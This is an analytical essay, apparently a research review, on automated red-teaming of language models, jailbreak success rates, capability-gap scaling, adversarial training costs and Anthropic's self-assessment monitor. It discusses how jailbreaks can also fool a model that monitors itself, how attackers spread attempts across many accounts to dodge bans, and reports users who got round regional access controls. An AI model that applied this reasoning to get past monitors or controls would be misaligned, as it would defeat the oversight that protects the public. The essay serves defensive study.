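Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, then $k=0.09/0.18=0.5$. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

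Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark open-ended answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even when accuracy was accounted for. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. This is probably because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake, a pattern Kim and colleagues found in their own data.

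In a defence, the equivalent would be a judge that passes a harmful reply because it has the same knowledge gap as the model that wrote it. Neither study tested this. The closest evidence comes from MAGIC, whose Qwen defender improved about twice as much when judged by Qwen as when judged by GPT-4o. That difference could come from a shared error, or from the defender learning what one particular judge would pass.

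Goel and colleagues also found that models learn more from a teacher unlike themselves. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved most when the two had made different mistakes beforehand. Differences in accuracy explained part of this, and controlling for them weakened the correlation between similarity and improvement from −0.85 to −0.35. If the finding carries over to safety, a defender would learn less from an attacker copied from it than from an equally good attacker built from a different model. GPT-Red, which started as a copy of an OpenAI model and helps to train other OpenAI models, may have this problem.

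Developers can't rely on better models to remove these shared blind spots. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though they compared only models from different developers. They warn that their results are correlations on multiple-choice tests and don't establish a cause.

By contrast, Franco found that jailbreaks exposed largely different weak spots in the three Claude models, with each failing on subjects that the others handled well. All three came from one company and presumably had similar safety training, so models with a common origin don't necessarily share weak spots. However, he used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the difference.

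### Gaps in the rules

When a model generates training data from written rules, the rules determine which subjects the data covers. Anthropic presents this as a strength of Constitutional Classifiers, because people can respond to a new threat by updating the rules and generating new data. But if the rules omit a harm, the data will include no examples of it as forbidden content. The judge may also miss the harm if it grades replies by the same rules.

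None of the published tests measures how many harms the rules leave out. Anthropic's experiment with removing rules for permitted content shows only that missing rules matter. A developer could roughly estimate the number of missing harms by having two teams write rules separately and comparing the lists. If each list covered many harms that the other didn't, there would probably be more that neither covered.

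### How well the remedies work

Removing the attacker's refusals is the simplest fix. Anthropic does this when it generates data for its classifiers and when it runs Anvil. Franco used open models that someone had modified to remove their refusals. This produces more attacks, but it doesn't help with attacks that the model wouldn't generate even without refusals.

Dreadnode tested a Meta model with 674 attacks in about three hours. According to Help Net Security, it chose Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 as both attacker and judge because other models refused some of the work. The reported 85% success rate therefore depends on Kimi's scoring of its own attacks. Franco's final count is less exposed to this problem because four of five judges from different companies had to agree, although one judge was a Qwen model, like his attackers.

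Mixing model families in this way is sensible, but the evidence suggests a modest benefit. Kim and colleagues call it "not a panacea". Franco's change of panel doesn't show how much the extra families contributed, because he also changed the number of votes required. The other families also joined only after the first round, in which the attacker and the fast scorer were both Qwen models, so any harmful reply the scorer missed never reached them. A better test would use several families to write the attacks and do the first round of scoring.

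Rewarding an attacker for variety can make rare attacks more common. If the model in the invented case split its successes evenly between classes A and B, it would be almost certain to find both, for a total of 2.0 classes instead of 1.6, but it still wouldn't find class C. The reward also depends on how the developer measures variety, since a count of shared words, like the one Perez and colleagues used, doesn't distinguish a new trick from a rewording. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) found trade-offs between covering many risks, varying the attacks and staying faithful to the intended test.

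Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, propose searching for categories of ordinary question, rather than individual prompts, that lead a model to break the rules for its character. This fits the problem, since a developer wants new classes of attack more than new examples of old ones. It also avoids strange strings that real users would never type. But the method deals with a model's character, not with jailbreaks, where users deliberately try to cause a failure.

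People can fill a gap by giving the attacker an example. If human testers find class C and the model can then produce a working variation on 1% of tries, 10,000 tries will yield about 100. OpenAI uses GPT-Red in this way, and researchers can give Anvil starting strategies. Neither company has published a comparison with and without the human examples, so outsiders don't know how much they add. A human starting idea made little difference in Anthropic's experiment on designing safety training, but those agents could draw on published methods, which may not exist for a new jailbreak.

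Tests with human attackers have the best record of revealing blind spots. They exposed the weakness that led Anthropic to replace its first classifiers with one that checks inputs and outputs together. Anthropic reports that this change cut successful jailbreaks in human red teaming by more than half.

The public challenge of February 2025 shows why an automated test can miss something that people find. Its more than 300,000 chats produced only one clear universal jailbreak. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random once in every 300,000 tries, Anthropic's automated test, which had 10,000 prompts, would have about a 3% chance of including one. But people improve on attempts that nearly worked rather than searching at random, and an automated attacker such as Anvil can now do the same.

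A defence can pass a test by human attackers and still have a gap. In the invented case, testers making 500 attempts would miss class C 61% of the time, and they would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. Once the developer trains on the attacks from a human test, those attacks no longer work as a held-out test. The defence should resist them, so testers need new attacks to find the next gap.

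Attacks in real traffic come from people the developer didn't choose, working towards goals it didn't set, so a safeguards report by Anthropic lists threat intelligence, monitoring and rapid response to new jailbreaks alongside its classifiers and bug bounty. But by the time the developer sees such an attack, someone has already used it. The developer also has to recognise it, usually with the help of another model. If that model has the same blind spot as the defence, a successful attack will look like an ordinary conversation.

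### Do people miss the same attacks?

People have blind spots too. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, never asked for malicious programs. A model could have filled that gap in minutes if told to cover computer code. Human testers also get tired, reuse templates and work in the languages they know. People and models are therefore worth combining if they miss different things, even if people aren't the better testers.

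The benefit of adding human testers depends heavily on how much their blind spots differ from the model's. In the invented case, adding 500 human tries raised the expected number of classes found by more than 0.5. If people, like the model, had no chance of finding class C, the same 500 tries would add only about 0.15.

Anvil's results allow a rough estimate of how many strategies both sides missed. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish, by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. People used 48 groups of strategies and Anvil used 36, with 30 in common. If the two searches were independent, the total number of groups would be about

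$$\frac{48\times36}{30}\approx58.$$

Together they found 54 strategies, which would leave only about four undiscovered. But the searches probably weren't independent, since researchers could give Anvil strategies they had learned from people, and some ideas are easier for anyone to think of. Both would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Claude also sorted the attempts into groups, so any new strategy it grouped with an old one wouldn't be counted.

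People and models may miss some of the same attacks, because models learn from human writing, including descriptions of past jailbreaks. An attack that nobody has written about may be hard for either to find. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. If the same happens with language models, human testers will find fewer attacks that the models miss as the models improve.

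For now, people probably add more variety than another model would. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which different models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than different people's did. Inventing a jailbreak is a creative task of a sort, so a developer that already has one good attacker model may learn more from a new group of human testers than from a second model.

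## Do defences keep pace as attackers become more capable?

More capable models are better at attacking other models, but they are also harder to jailbreak. In the largest published comparison, the two effects roughly cancelled out when attacker and target were equally capable. A fixed defence therefore becomes less effective as attackers improve. Anthropic's recent defences have made attacks take much more effort, but a persistent attacker can still get through many of them.

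### The gap between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models. The attackers were 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, modified so that they no longer refused requests. The 29 targets included closed models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, and the newest dated from the first half of 2025. Each attacker used methods that imitate human attackers and had up to 25 attempts to get an answer to each of 50 harmful requests. The success rate is the share of those requests that the target answered under the attacker's best method.

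The team measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and attack success fell fastest once a target outscored the strongest attacker, which scored 0.62.

For an attacker with score $a$ and a target with score $t$, Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as

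$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The gap is zero when the scores are equal and positive when the attacker's is higher. Using the median values they fitted across targets, the predicted success rate is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.73\,\delta-0.79)}}.$$

This gives an S-shaped curve. The attacker's success rate is close to zero when it is much weaker than the target, climbs steeply when the two models are similarly capable, and levels off near 100% when the attacker is much stronger. When the scores are equal, the formula predicts a 31% success rate. An attacker that scores 0.62 should succeed on about 9% of requests against a target that scores 0.80. If the models swap roles, the predicted rate is 68%.

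Panfilov and colleagues forecast how human testers will perform by assuming that a person would score 0.898 and that this score would not change. The table shows the results of their formula for that person and for an AI attacker whose score always matches its target's.

| Target's score | Human tester's predicted success | Matching AI attacker's predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 31% |
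| 0.898 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 31% |

If the forecast is right, human testers will find fewer and fewer flaws in new models, while a developer that builds its attacker from its latest model will keep finding them. This is probably the best quantitative argument for AI-led red teaming. The curve has some support beyond the models used to fit it, since the Qwen2.5 version closely matched results on held-out Gemini and OpenAI models.

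The forecast for people is much less reliable than the results for models, because no people took part. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their four methods don't cover everything a human tester might do, and that people apply what they discover on one request to the next. Human testers also make many more than 25 attempts and can use AI models themselves. Near the top of the scale, raising the target's score from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the prediction from 11% to 0.7%, so a few badly written test questions could change the forecast substantially.

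Targets with higher test scores also tend to be newer, and their developers may have put more work into safety training, so part of the apparent benefit of capability may come from that work. Four early Llama models show how much safety training can matter, because they resisted attackers far more capable than themselves and didn't fit the curve at all. Panfilov and colleagues think the three Llama 2 models resisted attacks partly by refusing too much, and that the fourth had probably received adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

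Specially trained attackers could also break the pattern. GPT-Red became a much better attacker than the model it was copied from, but its general knowledge presumably changed little, so MMLU-Pro wouldn't measure the improvement. Even among ordinary models, scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy were better predictors of attack success than scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion is part of the skill, but the evidence is only a correlation.

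The formula also predicts that a deployed model becomes easier to jailbreak as attackers improve. If a company releases a model that scores 0.80 and never updates it, the predicted attack success rate rises from 9% to 31% and then 65% as the best attacker available to outsiders goes from 0.62 to 0.80 and then 0.90. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to retest existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

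### What extra size and extra training achieve

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of model size and adversarial training separately. They used two model families that are now old, Pythia (released in 2023) and Qwen2.5 (released in 2024), and their largest model had 14 billion parameters.

Most of the tests involved classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The attacker adds a short string of text to an email that the model classifies correctly, and succeeds if the model then misclassifies it. Classification lets researchers compare tiny models with much larger ones. It resembles the job of a safeguard classifier, but is less like jailbreaking a chatbot.

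Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. In judging film reviews, attacks worked almost 100% of the time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. In detecting spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger models resisted attacks better on the one task that tested refusals of harmful requests, but those models had already had safety training.

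Adversarial training helped much more consistently. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new attacks to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but each round took so much more compute that they used more in total.

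Larger models also coped better with a small change to the attack. In training, the attack string always came at the end of the message. When the attacker put it slightly earlier, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker moved it to the beginning, training hardly helped models of any size.

Howe and colleagues then compared the costs. They asked how much computing an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, and how that amount rises as the defender spends more on adversarial training. If $A$ is the attacker's cost and $D$ is the defender's, their results follow roughly

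$$A\propto D^{s},$$

with $s$ below 1 for every model they studied. Suppose $s=0.5$. Doubling the spending on defence then raises the attacker's cost by only 41%, and the defender has to spend four times as much to double it. If both sides double their spending, the attacker gains ground.

Defenders could still spend less in total than attackers, because $s$ describes only growth. A developer spends computing on training once, while the attackers in this study spent it again on each message. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the computing in a Pythia model's original training worked about half the time. Adversarial training that used ten times as much computing as the attack cut that rate to under 10%. If the original training had cost $10 million, each attack would cost $10 and the defence $100. A universal jailbreak would remove much of the defender's advantage, because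 an attacker could find it once and reuse it.

The balance also shifted towards the defender as models grew. Howe and colleagues think that, if the trend continues, large, adversarially trained models could eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend. This extrapolates far beyond the models they tested, which had at most 12 billion parameters. They also left out safeguard classifiers and monitoring, and their strongest attack needs access to a model's internal calculations, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

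A follow-up, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), measures robustness by how much computation an attacker needs. It again found that larger models aren't better at resisting every kind of attack. This adds some support for the earlier finding, but the comparison again used small models released in 2024, in this case Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

### Stronger attackers against Anthropic's classifiers

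Evidence on recent large models comes mainly from Anthropic. 智东西 reports that Anvil usually succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model. This matches the pattern that Panfilov and colleagues found, and extends it to a far more capable attacker and to targets guarded by classifiers. The article doesn't give the size of the effect, so we can't tell from it whether Anvil improves faster than the defences do.

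Safeguards increased the number of messages Anvil needed by up to 28 times in the cyber tests, and newer classifiers about tripled the number of requests it needed to extract hidden reasoning. An attacker's cost per message would have to halve nearly five times to offset the 28-fold increase, but fewer than two times to offset the tripling.

These figures compare weaker and stronger defences. To test whether defences keep pace, Anthropic would also have to vary the attacker. It could run Anvil on last year's Claude against last year's classifiers, then on this year's Claude against this year's classifiers, and see whether the number of requests rose or fell. The over-refusal rate would have to be the same in both tests.

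Real traffic comes closer to testing whether defences keep pace, because attackers can switch to better models and methods whenever they like. Attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning succeeded far less often in this traffic after the classifiers improved, although Anthropic had changed other defences too. The people who want Claude's hidden reasoning are also probably different from those who want help with a weapon, who may be more persistent or better funded.

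Anthropic can also make its classifiers stricter by widening what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block in case some are dangerous. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The blocked requests include some for ordinary defensive work, such as finding software flaws that other tools can already find. If developers had to keep widening the margin with each generation, attack success rates might stay level while the models became less useful to security staff.

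### A monitor that improves with the model

Most classifiers need retraining when attackers change their methods. In October 2026, Anthropic described self-assessment, a monitoring method in which Claude itself rates the conversations. Anthropic hopes this will allow the method to improve with less effort. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the assessment can record the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused. The system has run since June on a large share of Claude's traffic.

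On Fable 5, Claude's checks catch 94% of the high-priority conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 78% of all the conversations it flags, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* reports that each check needs only about ten extra tokens, because Claude has already read the conversation. The checks add less than 2% to computing costs, whereas an earlier set of safeguards added about 24%.

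A false-positive rate of 1% still produces many false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose 100 of every million conversations are harmful and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 78 harmful conversations and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Staff couldn't read every flagged conversation, but they could start with the high-priority cases, or another model could sort the flags first.

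The 78% and 94% figures also depend on the classifier used for comparison. If that classifier and Claude both miss a harmful conversation, that conversation counts as neither a success nor a failure. Shared errors could be a bigger problem here because the model that judges the conversation also took part in it. A jailbreak that gets Claude to treat a request as harmless may also get it to classify the conversation as harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harmful activity, especially when users try to get round it.

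Prothom Alo reports that when researchers left examples of fraud and cyberattacks out of the training data, Claude still caught 90% of such cases. This is encouraging because it means the monitor can recognise kinds of harm it was not trained to flag. However, recognising familiar harms in unfamiliar disguises is a separate skill that matters more for stopping jailbreaks.

Detection plausibly improves as models do, since Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models judged harmful replies more accurately. A good test would be to have several generations of Claude assess the same conversations, including successful jailbreaks that people had checked. Even steady improvement might not be enough, because attackers also benefit from better models.

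### What a low failure rate means over many attempts

The lowest attack success rate in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.05%, or one in 2,000 attempts. It was for direct prompt injections by GPT-Red, but is a useful example of what a very low rate means for any kind of attack. The table uses the earlier formula for the probability of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts, $1-(1-p)^K$.

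| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% |

An attacker who succeeds on 0.05% of attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 1,390 attempts. At one request a second, the pace of the human experts in Anthropic's hidden-reasoning test, that would take 23 minutes. If a defence cuts the success rate to a tenth, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts. But if automation also makes each attempt ten times cheaper, a successful attack costs the same as before.

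Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either side. Suppose 5% of forbidden requests have a weakness that works on 1% of attempts, and the other 95% have none. The average success rate is still 0.05%, but an attacker who wants one particular answer has only a 5% chance of ever getting it. Across a set of requests, success tends to rise more slowly with more attempts than the formula predicts, because attackers succeed on the easy requests first. Panfilov and colleagues cite Hughes and colleagues, who found this slower rise, and Schaeffer and colleagues, who derived it from differences between requests.

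An attacker that learns from its failures does better than the formula predicts. Anvil's thousandth attempt, for example, may be far more likely to work than its first. Attempts also stop being independent once one succeeds, because the attacker can repeat the jailbreak, adapt it to other requests if it is universal, or publish it. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks accounts for some of this. A jailbreak scores higher if it works on many tasks, takes little skill to use, or is easy to find. Anthropic can also raise the rating if it expects a fix to take a long time.

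### Bans, rate limits and patches

The calculation so far assumes that nobody stops the attacker. Anthropic's usage policy, in the wording archived by ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, allows the company to "throttle, suspend, or terminate" a user's access. Suppose each attempt has a chance $p$ of working and a chance $d$ of getting the account banned. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the ban is

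$$\frac{p}{p+d}.$$

If each attempt has a 0.05% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of being detected and leading to a ban, an attacker has a 4.8% chance of succeeding before being banned. An attacker who can make 5,000 attempts without being banned has a 92% chance. Raising the detection rate to 10% reduces the attacker's chance from 4.8% to 0.5%. A monitor that detects only a small share of attempts can therefore protect a model well, provided that banned attackers cannot return.

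Bans do much less if the attacker can open new accounts. With 50 accounts, the chance of success rises back to 91%. The attacker needs about as many attempts as before but has to spread them over many accounts, so the value of a ban depends on how hard it is to get another account. 444's *Maga az Anthropic adott ki közleményt arról, hogy próbálták „rosszindulatú szereplők” biológiai* (2026) describes five cases from an Anthropic threat report in which scientists used Claude for biological research. The scientists got round the measures that exclude users in unsupported regions and hid the purpose of their work. Anthropic banned the accounts, but these users had already shown they could get past one form of access control. Anthropic said it wasn't sure what they intended.

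A rate limit of 100 attempts a day would increase the time the attacker needs for an even chance of success from 23 minutes to two weeks. This gives the developer longer to notice the failed attempts, but a rate limit, like a ban, works only if the attacker can't use many accounts at once.

Patching shortens the time a jailbreak works. If the attacker takes two weeks to find each jailbreak and the developer fixes it a day later, the attacker has a working one for one day in 15. If the fix takes a month, the attacker has one about two-thirds of the time. The faster fix makes a great difference against a scammer who needs fresh text every day, but one day may be enough for someone who needs a single set of instructions. If a patch blocks only the exact wording, the attacker may also easily find a variation that works.

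The developer has to notice a jailbreak before it can patch it. If self-assessment had a 78% chance of catching each harmful conversation, independent of the others, a jailbreak would have only about a 1% chance of going undetected three times in a row. But a disguise that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again. Bug bounties and human testers can find jailbreaks that the monitor keeps missing.

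### Who has the advantage?

Before release, the developer has most of the advantages. It can test the model with an attacker model whose safeguards are switched off, look at classifier scores, and retrain on whatever it finds. It can also use its newest model as the attacker before anyone else has access to it, so the attacker can be as capable as the model being tested. Outsiders who depend on open-weight models usually have to attack with something weaker. Fabian's forecast that open models would take 6 to 12 months to match the leading ones in cybersecurity gives a rough idea of how long this lead may last.

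After release, the attacker sees the finished defence and can choose whichever method it handles worst. In Google's tests on Gemini 2.5, old attacks mostly failed, but a new search still nearly always succeeded in one scenario. The attacker also has more time. According to 智东西, Anthropic expects attackers to spend weeks or months looking for flaws after a launch, whereas the developer has only hours or days to finish its tests beforehand. An automated attacker lets the developer test more in that time, but the developer still can't search for as long as everyone else combined.

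An attacker may need only one unprotected route into a model, so the developer has to protect them all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that was unrelated to jailbreaks and that training against an AI attacker would not have closed. The bioweapon classifiers were switched off on a platform that contractors used, and nobody at Anthropic had counted that platform as a risk. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read. Still, Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

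The attacker's advantage is smaller when an attack takes many steps. To complete a cyberattack, Anvil had to get a series of requests past the classifiers, and the developer had a chance to notice each one. If an attack has ten steps and the classifiers let through 80% of attempts at each, an attacker with only one try per step would succeed 11% of the time. But Anvil could retry every step, and it finished nearly all of its tasks. Whether the extra steps help the defender therefore depends on whether someone acts on the failed attempts.

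Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't ban users, limit the number of attempts or patch the copies already in use. The model's original training is then its only protection against later attackers. Closed models can get new defences, as long as the developer keeps paying for the work and updates older versions too.
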